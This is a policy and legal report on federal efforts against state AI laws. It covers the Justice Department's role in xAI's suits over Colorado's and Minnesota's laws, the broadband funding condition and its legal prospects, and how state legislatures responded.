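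Politically, the intervention closely matched the order. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted one official condemning laws that "force AI models to produce false results", which is nearly Trump's wording about Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Sacks saying that developers should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI". Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, called the filing one of the Task Force's first visible actions. That may be right, since the Civil Division has seats on the Task Force and the announcement quoted one of the division's leaders, but the announcement mentioned neither the Task Force nor the order.

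### Did a judge block Colorado's law?

On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung temporarily barred Attorney General Weiser from enforcing the law. *Colorado AI law in flux*, a summary for clients by another law firm, McDermott, says that a federal court blocked enforcement. The order did bind Weiser, but the summary leaves out that he had asked for it.

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had filed a joint motion for the pause on 24 April. In the motion, quoted by StateScoop, they explained that the legislature might soon replace the law and that Weiser did "not intend to enforce" either version until he had finished writing the rules to implement it. The law wasn't yet in force, so the pause didn't stop anything already under way.

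Chung's reasons, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records them, were that a pause would save the parties the cost of litigating, use the court's time efficiently and harm nobody. He didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. His order has three main terms:

1. Weiser may not open an investigation or any other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
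2. The same protection applies to any law that replaced or amended SB 24-205 in the 2026 legislative session.
3. xAI must file its request within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules under the old law or its replacement.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Colorado's pause in enforcement covers only xAI. Cooper and colleagues wrote that the state had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. The court's order is not limited to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law against anyone until the court ruled.

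### The replacement, and who deserves the credit

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls it a "substantive overhaul" that drops the "high-risk" category and the heavier governance duties, and focuses on giving consumers notice.

The timing suggests that the federal lawsuit may have prompted Colorado's legislature to act. Trump singled out the state's AI law in December, the Justice Department joined the suit against it in April, and three weeks later the law was gone. Earlier attempts at reform had failed in two regular sessions and a special one. National Law Review reported, after the joint court filing, that nobody had yet formally introduced a replacement bill, although the session was due to end on 13 May.

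But Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law long before the order. Polis and Weiser had both expressed doubts about it and warned that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the technology sector. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, Polis had publicly supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser opposed. In August 2025, four months before the order, the legislature delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026. A state working group proposed a rewrite in March 2026, before xAI sued. The proposed overhaul already included the 1 January 2027 start date when National Law Review wrote about it, before there was a bill.

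The agreed pause may even have reduced the pressure on legislators. Once Weiser had promised not to enforce the law until he had written rules, they could have ended the session in May without a new bill and companies would not have faced penalties on 30 June, but they passed the bill anyway. Most likely, the state already wanted a narrower law, the June deadline forced a decision, and the federal suit gave reluctant legislators another reason to accept the narrower version. The court record doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

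The federal government was left arguing against a law that Colorado had already repealed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) made the same point about the FTC's July proposal, which also used the old law as an example.

The lawsuit was still open in mid-November 2026. The docket showed no ruling on the merits and no request for an injunction, and the only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The clock on xAI's deadline won't start until Colorado adopts its final rules. EPIC noted that the new law removes many of the provisions at issue, which may make some or all of the claims moot. xAI might then have to amend its complaint to continue. Chung's order pausing enforcement also covers the new law. Unless he or Domenico ends the pause first, the law could take effect in January without the attorney general being able to enforce it.

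### Minnesota: a ban that a court did put on hold

Minnesota enacted its ban on 7 May 2026, five months after Trump signed the order. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Victims can sue, and the state can seek penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

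xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. That argument has support from people with little sympathy for the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) accepted that readers might reasonably dislike both Musk and nudification apps, but still saw real problems with the law, which it considered too loosely drafted.

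Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's law on 31 July, and again on 4 September after a hearing. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before acting. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". But *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks suits over state AI laws, notes that he didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The law stayed in effect for the moment, and the First Amendment question remained open.

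xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October it won. The federal appeals court in St. Louis, the Eighth Circuit, put the ban on hold while the case continues, according to a Reuters story in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Here "blocked" is accurate, as long as a reader understands that the block is temporary. The order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted, citing CBS Minnesota. Appeals judges usually consider a challenger's chances before granting this kind of relief, so the order is a modestly good sign for xAI, but it settles nothing about free speech.

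The Justice Department had a smaller part in this case than in Colorado's. On 18 August it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views without becoming a party, but it took no side on whether Frank should grant the injunction. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, described the filing as support for xAI's challenge. The title could lead a reader to think the department had asked the judge to stop the law, but a government can support some of a company's legal arguments without asking for the order the company wants.

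The filing also bears on Sacks's promise that the administration would not push back on child-safety laws. Minnesota defends its ban partly as a response to what it called a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine. The department stayed neutral on the injunction, so it didn't clearly break the promise. But it chose to enter a case over a law that a state presents as child protection, and the order's narrow exemption did not prevent this.

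### A second task force with a different job

By early December 2026, the department had joined one lawsuit over a state AI law and commented on another. It had started none of its own and appears to have filed in no other case. Private companies have been more active. For example, xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026.

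In November 2026 the department announced another AI group, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported that it would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026), the group's stated aim is to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

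The January group was set up to challenge state restrictions on AI, while the November group pursues people and companies that misuse it. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", the administration's term for AI. The department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) presents this as part of a commitment to "investigate and prosecute SI misconduct". The department has not publicly explained how the two groups will work together, and their work could overlap because civil enforcement is a broad category. But companies should expect the new task force to bring federal scrutiny of their own conduct rather than relief from state law.

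## The threat to withhold federal money and how states responded

The order also tries to influence states through federal grants. A condition on a grant leaves the state's law in force, so companies must still obey it and courts still apply it. But keeping the law can cost the state federal money, and its legislature may decide that the law isn't worth the loss.

Congress has successfully used the threat of withholding money to change state laws. In 1984 it wanted a national drinking age of 21, which it may have had no power to impose directly. It instead told the Transportation Secretary to withhold a small share of highway money, 5% at first, from states with a lower age. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). By the end of 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21, although the federal statute had not overridden any state's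 law.

Congress set the condition in that case. The main legal weakness of the order's condition is that no statute ties broadband money to AI laws.

### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. In June 2023 the NTIA divided the money among 56 states and territories.

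Section 5(a) of the order threatens states' non-deployment funds, the part of their BEAD money that won't go into building networks. Under the original rules, states could spend these funds on related services such as telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. In June 2025 NTIA told states to choose the cheapest bids and withdrew its approval for all non-construction spending. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), NTIA blamed Biden-era requirements for the programme's failure to "put a single shovel in the ground". The cheaper bids left about $21 billion unspent, half of the fund.

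Republicans in Congress had also tried to use BEAD against state AI laws during the 2025 moratorium fight. But as Bullock pointed out, the final drafts put a state's BEAD money at risk only if the state accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. The order threatens any state that has a law on the Commerce list, even if the state accepts no new funding.

Section 5(b) could reach much more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of that is in discretionary grants. Bullock expected most of these to prove out of reach, because Congress never anticipated that agencies would withhold them over AI laws. Some statutes, though, may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason. In June 2026 the White House had given no indication of withholding money from any state over AI, according to *Trump tried to block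 state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News ran. (The story also found no sign of court action against a state's AI law, which overlooks the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado in April.)

### From a disclosure law to a lost grant

Take New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt and disclose safety protocols. The state would lose broadband money under section 5(a) only after the following steps:

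1. The Commerce Department names the act on its list of "onerous" laws. Commerce must list laws that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution, so it would probably argue that the act does this.
2. NTIA issues a policy notice that makes states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds. The notice must also explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens the broadband programme.
3. NTIA applies the notice and refuses New York its share.

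New York could then sue, and a judge would decide whether NTIA had the power to refuse the money. The state could enforce the act during the case, and the act would remain law even if the state lost, unless the legislature repealed it.

By early December 2026 the Commerce Department appeared not to have completed the first step.

### Has Commerce published its list?

Some websites say the Commerce Department has published its list of state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the department published the list on 11 March 2026, the day it was due, and named four laws: Colorado's AI act, California's SB 53 and AB 2013, and the RAISE Act.

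The wiki's claim that Commerce listed four state laws is almost certainly wrong. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the list or the broadband conditions. Cooper and colleagues, the Jenner & Block lawyers who wrote about the Colorado suit, also reported in late April that the list had not appeared. The wiki's author probably assumed that the list came out on its deadline. The four laws are plausible choices, since commentators had already named most of them as likely targets, but Commerce had published no finding on any of them. A company or legislator who relied on the page would wrongly believe that Commerce had condemned all four.

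The policy notice is also late. On 6 March, NTIA postponed it to review the comments it had received and to hear again from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that guidance on the remaining money would come "this summer". She said the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

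NTIA's notice of 3 September mainly concerned construction. States may use some of the $21 billion to connect homes and businesses that the first round missed. The agency left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), and said the next day that this guidance wasn't coming right away. The guidance will still have to specify which states lose money over their AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* noted. On 30 September six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

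The new construction round also reduces the sum at stake, because the AI condition should not apply to money that goes into construction. A policy institute at New York Law School initially estimated that the round could take $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

The delay has also weakened the threat because states without any AI laws are waiting for the same money, so a legislature that repealed its AI law today would gain nothing from NTIA. But nobody knows which laws Commerce will list, so a cautious legislator might avoid AI legislation altogether.

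### Whether the condition would survive in court

In *Dole*, the Supreme Court set out what makes a funding condition lawful. The spending must serve the general welfare. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that states know what they are agreeing to. The condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and it can't require a state to do something unconstitutional. The financial pressure also can't be so great that it amounts to compulsion. South Dakota was not compelled to raise its drinking age, because it stood to lose only a small part of its highway money. The condition also related to the purpose of that money, because a higher drinking age had an obvious connection to road safety.

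The Supreme Court first found a condition on federal funding too coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, could have lost all of its existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The money at risk was over 10% of the average state's budget.

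States would probably struggle to show that the AI condition is coercive in this sense. Divided equally among 56 states and territories, $21 billion would come to a single payment of $375 million each, which is much closer to South Dakota's highway money than to Medicaid. But Roberts also objected in *NFIB* to surprising states with new conditions on programmes they had already joined. That gives the states a stronger argument, because they joined BEAD years before anyone proposed a condition on AI laws.

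States also have a good argument that the condition is unrelated to broadband. The order says that fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that use them. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously", since a law on what AI companies must disclose has no realistic effect on an internet provider's ability to lay cable. Congress also set no such condition. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order, told Roth that the 2021 law "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

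The closest precedent comes from a dispute over immigration. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, the Transportation Department made cooperation a condition of all its grants. States sued, and in November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, that its decision was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the conditions violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. Bullock cautioned a month later that higher courts might not uphold the ruling.

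BEAD gives the government two defences that Bullock did not find in the transport case. First, 47 U.S.C. 1702(o) exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes the second Rhode Island ground much harder to use. Section 1702(n) also lets a court hearing a suit under the BEAD statute overturn NTIA's decisions essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that this limit doesn't apply to a claim that NTIA exceeded its powers, because such a claim doesn't arise under the BEAD statute. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but the exception is narrow.

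Bullock concluded that "no one knows for sure" who would win, though he gave the states at least a decent chance. The states seem to have the better arguments about what Congress authorised, but the government has the better procedural position. Even if the government lost, a lawsuit could hold up a state's money for years, and Bullock thought that prospect alone might discourage some states from passing AI laws.

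### California takes the money

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 over a different BEAD condition gives some idea of how a state might respond. It was about California's internet rules rather than its AI laws, and money for building networks rather than the leftover funds.

California had until 1 November to accept a construction grant of about $1.4 billion. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) said that if the state accepted, it would be unable to enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. Advocacy groups urged it to refuse. California took the money but disputed the conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and its rules requiring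 a carrier to serve everyone in an area. Two days later, NTIA had not changed its position, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

California's acceptance of BEAD money complicates a common prediction about the AI condition. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, two commentators Bullock quoted, argued in 2025 that small conservative states need the money while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". California perhaps could have afforded to refuse it. If NTIA ever imposes the AI condition, other states may likewise accept the money and dispute what they agreed to.

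### What state legislatures did

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, S&P Global reported, citing the tracking firm MultiState. The order doesn't seem to have reduced the number of new proposals. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans had sponsored some of them. But bill counts don't show how many legislators dropped an idea or wrote a milder bill.

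The states that regulate the most advanced models went ahead with their laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act mirrors many of California's requirements, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*.

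Illinois went further than either. Its legislature almost unanimously passed a similar bill that also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. When the Associated Press asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill was law by October, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

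Many state proposals became narrower. The Associated Press found that legislators had retreated from broad attempts to regulate AI, such as holding developers responsible for bias, and had returned with more targeted bills. It attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry. In Colorado, too, leaders wanted a narrower law well before the order. The trend therefore began before the order, though the order may have encouraged it.

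There is better evidence of direct pressure from the White House. Axios reported in April that it was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, and described its calls to state legislators as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". This partly supports Bullock's prediction that the order would have most effect in Republican-led states, where politicians have reason to avoid a conflict with Trump. But he expected the pressure to come largely from the threat to grants, whereas Axios described phone calls. Axios didn't report which bills changed as a result.

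Other evidence points the opposite way. Republicans in Illinois voted for one of the country's most demanding AI laws, and Florida's Ron DeSantis kept defending his state's right to regulate AI after Trump signed the order. In March, two Republican senators from rural states, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Jerry Moran of Kansas, joined Collins in urging NTIA to use the leftover money for another construction round. Fischer later said she would work to free more of it for uses such as precision farming technology. The senators objected to the delay, not the AI condition, but withholding the money hurts the president's allies as well as his opponents.

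NTIA approved the construction plans of California and Illinois last, probably by coincidence rather than as punishment. It had approved every other state's plan by the end of June. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, told Roth she found it hard to believe that two of the most Democratic states were last by chance. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application. AI laws don't explain the pattern well, because NTIA had already approved New York's plan even though New York had passed the RAISE Act, while Illinois was still waiting even though it had not yet enacted its AI safety law. NTIA approved the last two plans by early September.
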